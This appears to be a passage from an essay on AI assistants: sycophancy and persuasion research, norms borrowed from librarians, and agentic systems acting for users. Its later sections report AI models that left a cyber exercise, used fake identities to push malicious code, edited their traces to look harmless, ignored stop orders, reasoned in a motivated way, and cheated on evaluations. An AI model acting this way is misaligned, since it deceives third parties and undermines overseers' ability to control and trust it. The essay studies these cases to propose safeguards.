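The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic reply with people who got the disapproving one, so they combine the effects of flattery and criticism. The study had no neutral reply because readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so user ratings seem unlikely to expose the problem.

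In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic assistant came to rate it closer to friends and family as a source of advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

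These effects are small. All the versions ran on GPT-4o, now several generations old, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm. But they let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. Those who did chose it because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

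### Persuasion by quantity

An assistant can also move people away from what they believe. The largest test so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published later that year. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

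The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The team followed up on one model and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Giving the model information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence helped much more, raising the effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. So in conversation, a long series of claims that nobody else sees is a greater danger than a message that fits one person perfectly.

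A model with web search checked 466,769 of these claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

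The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it didn't persuade more people. A model that has to produce many claims quickly probably runs out of accurate ones. This gives some hope that a company could reward accuracy without losing much that users value, but a company that rewards persuasion will get falsehoods even if it doesn't intend to.

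Readers are poor at catching false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters paid to prepare. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Their advantage came from volume, since they wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had received further coaching. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

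All these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. In ordinary use, the subject may never come up, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

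The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about one and 21 percentage points. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of people in the hidden campaign never saw a mention of basic income.

This is good news about secret political campaigns, with some qualifications. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and if it faded as much as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 0.05 would remain after several months. The hidden effect would presumably fade too. The experiment also tested a topic that assistants had to bring up themselves. When someone asks an assistant which party has the better tax policy, the assistant doesn't have to raise the subject, which Velez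 and colleagues found very hard to arrange.

### Whether both sides are enough

Balanced answers seem to make some difference. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either promoted its benefits or weighed its pros and cons. The one-sided version left people 0.168 standard deviations more favourable towards social media than the balanced one, and 0.101 more favourable three weeks later. In a much smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. These changes aren't necessarily bad, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

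People who disagree can also like the same balanced answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed policy issues, such as gun control. They define a neutral answer as one that wins the highest approval the opposing sides can share equally. Answers with a short paragraph for each side came closest to this standard most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and people rated them less than 10% below answers that simply took their side. So partisans may be nearly as satisfied with an assistant that doesn't favor their politics.

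But approval can't show whether the paragraphs are true, and readers who miss false claims in a one-sided conversation will probably miss them in a balanced one. If an answer makes 20 claims for each side and 19% of them are false, the reader gets seven or eight false ones and would need 80 minutes to check all 40 at two minutes each. An answer can also give each side 150 words but make 12 specific claims for one and only four for the other, filling the remaining space with generalities. If each claim adds 0.3 points, as in the UK experiments, the first side gains a 2.4-point advantage from an answer that looks fair.

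An editor of a balanced answer should consider the number of claims as well as the word count, and remove claims that do little to explain the question. The reader then has less to check. The answer also loses some of the sheer quantity of claims that makes models so persuasive, but this matters only if the answer was meant to persuade.

### Confiding in an assistant

People confide in chatbots in a way they don't with an encyclopedia. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys, some of them from 2026, showing that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Many young people also find it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. Other recent surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

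Such surveys can't show that the conversations cause the depression. Suppose 200 people in 1,000 are depressed, and 20% of them confide in a chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 40 of the 120 people who confide are depressed, or 33%, against 18% of those who don't. A survey would find a strong link even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody's mood, or improved it slightly. Following the same people over time would help, but random assignment is better. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic assistant affected people's emotional well-being no differently than the neutral or challenging one. But three weeks is short, and researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to confide in a chatbot for two years.

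The design of assistants may encourage such intimacy, since they write "I understand" and "I feel", and many have names and voices. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of the ethics of this human-like presentation. Most identify risks, such as deceiving people about what they are talking to or making them rely on assistants too much. Some describe benefits, for example for people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Few link a particular feature to a measured harm, so a company can't yet tell from them whether removing "I feel" would help.

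The reference norms apply to advice, though they offer little guidance on friendship. An assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel knows as little about the other side as a librarian knows about a patient's medical history. The assistant can say so and ask how the other person sees the quarrel. The sycophantic models that Cheng and colleagues tested mentioned the other person's perspective much less often than the non-sycophantic ones did.

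### A librarian also talks to one person

Librarians help people in private conversations that aren't published for the public to criticize. Their norms for finding out what someone needs, keeping their own convictions out of the answer and referring people elsewhere don't depend on everyone reading the same text. So if an encyclopedia's rules fit an assistant poorly, perhaps companies should hold it to a librarian's norms.

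The comparison with a librarian works well for the conversation itself. A librarian who told every visitor that their theory was brilliant would be doing the job badly, however highly the visitors rated it. But a reference interview usually ends with a book or article that other people have read and reviewed, while a conversation with an assistant more often ends with the assistant's own words. Linking to good sources partly restores that shared reading, provided the user opens them.

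The librarian's colleagues provide another safeguard. They overhear conversations at the desk, take over when one of them doesn't know enough to help, and may notice that one of them always agrees with professors. New librarians also learn by watching experienced ones. An assistant has no such colleagues, and a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute.

A library's limited hours matter more than they seem to, because closing time and other people waiting bring conversations to an end. If a visitor came back every other day for three weeks to discuss their marriage, a librarian would eventually mention a counsellor. An assistant is available at three in the morning, which helps someone who has nobody else to ask, but nothing ends the conversation. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant were more likely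 than users of a neutral one to feel they had already discussed their problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to feel understood by someone close to them. A company could have its assistant suggest talking to a particular friend or a professional when someone keeps returning to the same problem.

An assistant is easier to supervise than a librarian in one respect. Researchers who posed as ordinary visitors to test librarians could ask each one a question only once or twice before arousing suspicion, and they could never find out what the same librarian would have told a different visitor at the same moment. A tester can ask the same version of a model the same question a thousand times and change only who seems to be asking.

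### Remedies

An impersonal style won't prevent sycophancy, though the encyclopedia editors who chose one for their chatbot had good reasons. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, a neutral, machine-like endorsement affected people's judgement of the conflict as much as a warm one did. Tone may still matter during training, since Ibrahim and two coauthors reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An impersonal style may also make people less inclined to treat the assistant as a friend, though this needs testing.

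Telling people that a reply came from an AI may not reduce its influence. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warning about political bias can have more effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT discussed an economic question with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on it, and tried to persuade them of the economists' view. It persuaded people less if they had first read that it was biased, so the warning made them less likely to accept what was probably the better-supported answer. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites earlier work in which recognising a chatbot's bias did little to reduce its influence.

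Another proposal, from *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), is to replace the assistant's single voice with several. This could bring some disagreement back into a private conversation. But one company would still choose all the voices, and the reader would have more claims to check.

Publishing sample answers would give readers back some of the common text they lose when answers are tailored to each person. Stray and colleagues released their 200 prompts and 1,600 answers, so anyone can look up what a model wrote about abortion and dispute it. A company could do the same for each new version of its assistant, with answers to several hundred common questions on disputed subjects. It should include some long conversations in which the user keeps objecting, since an assistant may give a sound first answer and abandon it after repeated objections. Outsiders should choose some of the questions,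 because a company would be tempted to prepare its assistant for questions it chose itself.

Published answers to an anonymous user still wouldn't show what the assistant tells farmers. To find that out, an auditor has to create users with different histories and compare the answers they get. The auditor can measure the difference by counting the words an editor would have to move to give one user's answer the same proportions as the other's. For the farmer and the critic of farming, the count is 100 words out of 300, although the average of their answers showed nothing wrong. Auditors should also compare the factual claims and the sources. Some differences are legitimate. A child and a hydrologist need different explanations of how algae use up oxygen, but both should learn that most reliable sources blame fertiliser. A workable rule is that an assistant may adapt its vocabulary, length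 and examples to the reader, but may not change its facts or the weight of the evidence unless the reader asks for one side.

An auditor can't try every combination of characteristics. With ten remembered details, changing one at a time takes 11 profiles instead of 1,024, but it misses effects that appear only in combination. OpenAI had that problem in 2025, when changes that each looked beneficial seem to have produced a sycophantic model when combined. Testing a random sample of the other combinations as well would catch some of these effects.

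Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before its release. Outside auditors would need accounts whose memories they can fill in, and would have to repeat the tests after each update. Testing with invented users means nobody has to read real people's conversations, but invented users are a poor substitute for someone who has confided in the same assistant for two years. A company that wants to study such long-term users will have to ask their permission.

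## What changes when the system acts

People who get advice from an assistant usually still have to act on it themselves, but increasingly they can hand over that part too. Suppose somebody buys a coat for £200, the zip breaks within a week, and they ask an assistant whether the shop owes them a refund. A good answer gives the shop's policy and the law, with links to both, and explains that a lot depends on how the zip broke. Then the customer writes "get my money back" to a system that can read their email, log in to their account with the shop and send messages in their name. An hour later, the system may have filled in a complaint form, turned down an offer and booked a courier. The reference norms cover the answer about the refund, but they don't help in deciding whether the system should have taken these actions.

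### How a model becomes a system that acts

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agentic system into two parts, the model and a harness, which is ordinary computer code that runs the model repeatedly. The harness sends the model the customer's request and a list of tools, such as email search and a web browser. The model writes a command, for instance to search the customer's email for the order. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next command. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

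If hₜ is the text so far, aₜ the next command and oₜ the result of running it, then each round consists of

aₜ ~ p(a | hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The first line describes the same sampling that produces any answer. The new element is oₜ, which comes from the world and may be a message from the shop. The command may also have changed something in the world before the model generates more text.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to store whatever the system needs to remember. On a long task, the text eventually exceeds what the model can take in, so the harness has the model summarise its work and the system continues from the summary. If the customer mentioned early on that store credit was no use to them and the summary leaves this out, the system no longer has that information.

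The system also needs permissions, which the customer grants by giving it access to their accounts. These permissions are usually much broader than the task requires. A system that can email the shop about a coat can generally email anybody about anything, and the recipients may not know that a machine wrote the messages.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress by a "time horizon". foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains how it works. Researchers time human experts on tasks of different lengths, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. A simple curve of this kind is

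P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones to keep up.

In March 2025 METR put the horizon of the best public models at about an hour. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of the tasks leading models could complete by themselves in its cybersecurity tests had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

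A 50% success rate is too low for most things people would delegate. If b is 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person six hours or less. A person could probably get the refund in less than an hour, so length alone would not rule out delegating it to such a model, though METR's tasks involve more software work than persuading shopkeepers.

### Where the reference norms run out

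Suppose the shop offers the customer £200 in store credit. A librarian or an ordinary assistant would explain the offer and leave the decision to the customer. The agentic system has to accept it, refuse it or ask the customer, and the right choice depends on how much authority the customer has given it. "Get my money back" seems to rule out credit, but perhaps the customer would prefer it to a month of argument. The system may also have to pay £8 for a courier, which the customer didn't mention.

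Part of the answer is the rule that a system should ask a clarifying question when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm from being wrong, exceeds the trouble of asking. A wrong answer often wastes only a minute of reading, but a wrong action has to be undone or, if that is impossible, lived with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customer doesn't want the credit. It would then be worth only £120 to them, and because accepting it ends their claim, they would be £80 worse off. The expected loss is £8, which easily justifies a short question. The system can draft the complaint form without asking, because the customer can delete the draft.

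However, asking the customer doesn't protect the shop. If the customer broke the zip by forcing it, the system could still tell the shop that it arrived broken, or get the bank to reverse the payment, and the customer might happily agree to either. Unlike a false answer, which misleads the person who asked for it, a false complaint misleads someone who never chose to deal with the system. Librarians have thought about readers who misuse books, but they don't act on a reader's behalf.

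Someone who has had enough of an answer can just stop reading, but stopping a system that acts can take further work. If the customer decides to have the zip mended instead of seeking a refund, the system has to cancel the courier and withdraw the complaint. Halting at once could leave things in a worse state than finishing. The system also mustn't try to get around an instruction to stop so that it can get the refund.

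These problems accumulate over a long task. If each step carries a 0.5% chance that the system exceeds its authority, a task of 30 steps carries a chance of

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%

An error rate that would be acceptable for single answers is far too high for a system that takes 30 actions before anyone checks its work.

### The incident of July 2026

Some of AISI's tests measure how well advanced models carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 the institute asked seven models to get into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs that AISI's *Incident Report* covers, a model went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

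In the most serious run, a system using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another system posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later runs found and used the accounts it had left behind.

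Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". If the attempt had worked, AISI would have received the right piece of data. An editor who checked it for accuracy, tone and sourcing would have passed it, because the problem was how the system got it.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the exercise ran without the safeguards on its generally available models. Nobody had told the systems to leave strangers alone, because AISI thought models with alignment training didn't need the instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible within its limits, but some systems broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to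 solve it properly.

### Asking a model and watching what it does

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the summary of the system's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then resumed the task from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

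With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when the task resumed, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section ordering it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The order made a very large difference, but people would want more than 88% compliance with a direct order from a system that can access their bank account.

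Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The models also write out some of their reasoning before they act. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit thought about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and often for bad reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so the file was no evidence either way. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly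 invalid favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas careless reasoning would be expected to err in both directions. They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic had described much the same thing in September after studying earlier incidents, along with "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Newer models did better in some tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that this might be a test of its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or this kind of awareness explains the improvement. If it is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that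 this OpenAI model also attacked, and did so more often than two of its predecessors.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, however, Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no sabotage when they tested four earlier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI also warns that the July incident involved a small number of events under particular conditions. The incident is good evidence that such conduct is possible, but not of how common it is in everyday uses such as handling a refund request.

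### Cheating and pleasing the grader

Milder misconduct is much easier to find. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Even if a system cheated in only 1% of its tasks, a customer who delegated ten tasks a week would get about five dishonest results a year.

One likely cause is training that rewards results. A developer might train a system on thousands of practice refunds and give it one point whenever the money arrives. If an honest complaint succeeds in 60% of cases and a false claim that the zip arrived broken succeeds in 90%, lying earns 0.3 points more on average. In the formula for post-training, with β at 0.05, that difference multiplies the odds of lying by e⁶, or about 403. A model that lied in 1% of runs before this training would then lie in 80%. Sycophancy arises in the same way, but in the refund example the system deceives the shop,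 and the user gets what they wanted.

Besides a trick for refunds, a model may learn the more general habit of doing whatever its grader wants. Graders and users mostly want the same things, and while they do, an editor reading the finished answers could easily miss this habit.

According to AISI, the systems in the July incident acted as they did to complete the task they had been set. This explanation fits a model that has learned only to persist as well as it fits one that has learned to please its grader.

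### Whether this is still a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans can fairly reply that they never wrote about such systems. Their *Science* paper distinguishes large models from "more agentive systems", such as some in robotics. They accept that people may need to debate how to handle future systems that are more like intelligent agents, but treat that as a separate question from what large models do now. The textbook definition of an agentic system as a model plus a harness supports this distinction, because the model could still be a kind of library that the harness queries.

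In 2026, distinguishing the model from the system that acts no longer sets the problem aside, because people already use these systems and the misconduct comes largely from the model. The harness only passes commands along. In AISI's exercise, systems went out of bounds seven times as often with Mythos 5 as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with a library fits poorly here, since a library's choice of books does not normally determine whether a reader goes on to deceive a stranger.

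Shalizi's more ambitious reply is that telling a model to be an agent only yields agent-like text. In a footnote, he considers the idea that a model does have one goal, to forget its prompt, because a model that wrote forever would drift back to its own long-run mixture of text. He adds that this isn't what people have in mind.

Shalizi's account explains the replays surprisingly well. It doesn't require Mythos 5 to have had a settled belief that the maintainer was real, and if the model did have one, its attack would be puzzling. A direct question about harm and a half-finished hacking exercise are different prompts, and different kinds of text tend to follow them. Models show the same split when they use a word in one sense but define it in another. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

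None of this helps the maintainer, because once a harness runs the commands, agent-like text creates real accounts and sends real messages. The harness also undermines Shalizi's claim that models lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it responds to departures from a set temperature and stops when the room is warm enough. A system that tries another route after a refusal and stops when the money arrives behaves in much the same way. Shalizi could reply that this goal belongs to the whole system and not to the model inside it. That seems right, but the customer gives the whole system access to their email.

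In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi also argue that models are not optimizers and that they increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason. Some failures of agentic systems surely come from confusion rather than scheming, but a confused system with somebody's bank login needs limits at least as much as a single-minded one. Farrell and Shalizi mention only in passing that optimizers do adjust a model's weights during training. This deserves more attention, because a system could learn to lie for a refund through training that rewards results.

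Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, would reserve the word "agential" for things that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living organisms. They call the agency of language models a facade. They may be right, but a false complaint from a language model causes a shop the same problem whether or not the model has real agency.

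### Delegated agency and who answers for it

Another reply accepts that these systems act but holds people responsible for those actions. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only people can make commitments, judge whether something is correct and bear responsibility. Whoever uses a model's output must therefore answer for it, however capable the model becomes. On this view, alignment is "constraint engineering within human institutions", and trying to match a machine's goals to ours rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a machine is.

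This account of responsibility holds up well. Nobody expects Mythos 5 itself to make amends to the maintainer. AISI declared a security incident, stopped the runs, contacted those affected and accepted that its own choices had contributed. The Canadian tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake and made it pay.

Fenoglio also claims that the practical standing of any output depends entirely on people taking it up. This is plausible for an answer, since a false sentence about a coat does nothing until somebody reads it. But an action can take effect without anyone reading the output, so people may consider what the system did only afterward. For example, a bank's computer may reverse a payment automatically, and in July one system found and used accounts that another had left.

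Delegation also separates responsibility for an action from the decision to take it. When a customer sends a friend to complain to a shop, the customer knows roughly what the friend would and wouldn't do. AISI's own experts did not expect what their systems did. Holding the customer responsible settles who compensates the shop, but it doesn't settle whether the system should lie, and the customer can't control a choice they never hear about. Somebody still has to write the constraints in "constraint engineering".

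They can do so without settling whether the system has a mind. A stockbroker's trading program has no opinions, but the firm still limits how much it may buy, records its orders and makes sure that staff can switch it off. AISI (2026) similarly describes alignment in neutral terms, as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 failed by that standard, whatever one thinks about its beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald's question, whether a model can mean what it writes or only borrows its meaning, can stay open too.

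Whether a system has goals still matters for choosing safeguards. If misconduct comes mostly from unfortunate prompts, testing many prompts should reveal most of it. But if a system has learned to do what its grader rewards, it may behave well whenever it can tell it is being tested.

### Employees, fiduciaries and civil servants

The long-established norms for people who act on others' behalf are an obvious place to look for guidance on systems that act. An employee follows reasonable instructions within a job, and the employer is generally liable for wrongs the employee commits in doing it. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests before their own, stay within the authority the client gave them, and account for what they did. A civil servant carries out an elected government's policy, but must obey the law and treat members of the public fairly.

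| | Employee | Fiduciary | Civil servant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts for | An employer | A client | The public, through the government |
| If the shop offers credit | Follows instructions or asks a manager | Does what is best for the client, within the authority given | Applies the rule that covers all such cases |
| Owes the shop | Whatever the law and company policy require | Honesty, but no help | A fair hearing and reasons |
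| Difficulty for an agentic system | It may have two employers | It may press outsiders too hard | It can't take the customer's side |

The employee norm is attractive because it is familiar and because employees can be told to stop. But it is unclear whether the system works for the customer or for the company that built it. Suppose the shop pays that company a commission whenever a customer accepts credit. An employee of the company could properly follow an instruction to recommend the credit, but a fiduciary for the customer could not take the commission without the customer's informed consent. Someone who gives the system access to their email and bank account trusts it roughly as they would trust a lawyer, so the fiduciary norm fits better here.

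Fiduciary loyalty burdens everyone else. A human representative gets tired, charges by the hour and has a reputation to lose, all of which protects the other side. A system can send its twentieth message as easily as its first. If 1,000 customers each have a system that sends a shop 20 messages, and each message takes a minute to read, the shop needs 333 hours to read them all. A rule for agentic systems therefore has to limit how hard they press, whereas the rules for lawyers can largely rely on lawyers getting tired.

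When a system makes a claim to a shop on someone's behalf, it would help if the system had the duties a civil servant has to outsiders. The shop should be able to find out that it is dealing with a machine and whom the machine represents, get reasons for the claim, and reach a person. These duties are even better suited to a system that works for a government office or decides refunds for the shop, because the people it makes decisions about can't choose a different system.

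A civil servant who merely carries out orders is a poor model for a system that acts. Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on the political scientist Herbert Simon, point out that officials constantly choose between aims that no common scale can measure. For example, the American agency that ran public works in the 1930s had to weigh stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. Officials at every level also adjust to one another and revise their goals as they go. Systems that simply obey a leader's orders would remove the places where somebody might notice that an order was a bad one.

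For a personal task like the refund, the best starting point is probably a fiduciary with narrow authority, who also owes outsiders honesty and an explanation. All these human norms rely on two things that agentic systems lack. One is a penalty felt by the person who acts, such as dismissal or the loss of a licence, so the penalty has to fall on the company or the user instead. The other is common sense about unstated limits. A trainee in a security course wouldn't need to be told not to deceive a stranger in order to finish an exercise. Developers have to train that restraint into a system, and until they can show that it holds, the harness should enforce the most important limits.

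### What carries over from the reference desk

Keeping records matters more when a system acts. A customer needs a log, like Wikipedia's version history, that lists each message, payment and form and the permission the system used for it. AISI could reconstruct the July incident because it had full transcripts of the runs. The public traces were less reliable, since the system had altered some of them to look harmless. The log therefore has to be kept where the system can't edit it.

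The norm of giving sources still applies, with some changes. For each consequential action, the system should cite the instruction that authorised it and the evidence it relied on, just as an encyclopedia cites a book for a sentence. "The zip was broken on arrival" would need a photograph or a statement from the customer. A checker could then test this support as it would test a citation. It should look at the evidence, not the system's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

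Mistakes still have to be corrected when a system acts, but more people have to be told. After the incident, AISI worked with the site that hosted the software project to remove what the systems had left there and to notify the users the systems had dealt with. If a system has made a false claim to the shop, someone has to tell both the customer and the shop, withdraw the claim, and return any money the shop paid because of it.

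When the system complains to a shop on a customer's behalf, it should argue the customer's case rather than stay neutral, although it should still weigh the shop's position fairly when advising the customer whether to complain. Answering first and correcting misunderstandings later also doesn't work when an action is hard to undo, so the system needs permission in advance, preferably with a spending limit and an expiry date. If the customer authorises up to £20 in costs for two weeks, a misunderstanding about couriers can't cost more than £20.

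The rule about stopping has no counterpart in reference works. The harness should be able to cut off the system's access without waiting for the model to agree, and it should do so in an order that leaves nobody stranded, cancelling the courier before it cuts off email. The customer should be able to test this on something small, such as a return they don't mind losing, before trusting the system with anything bigger.
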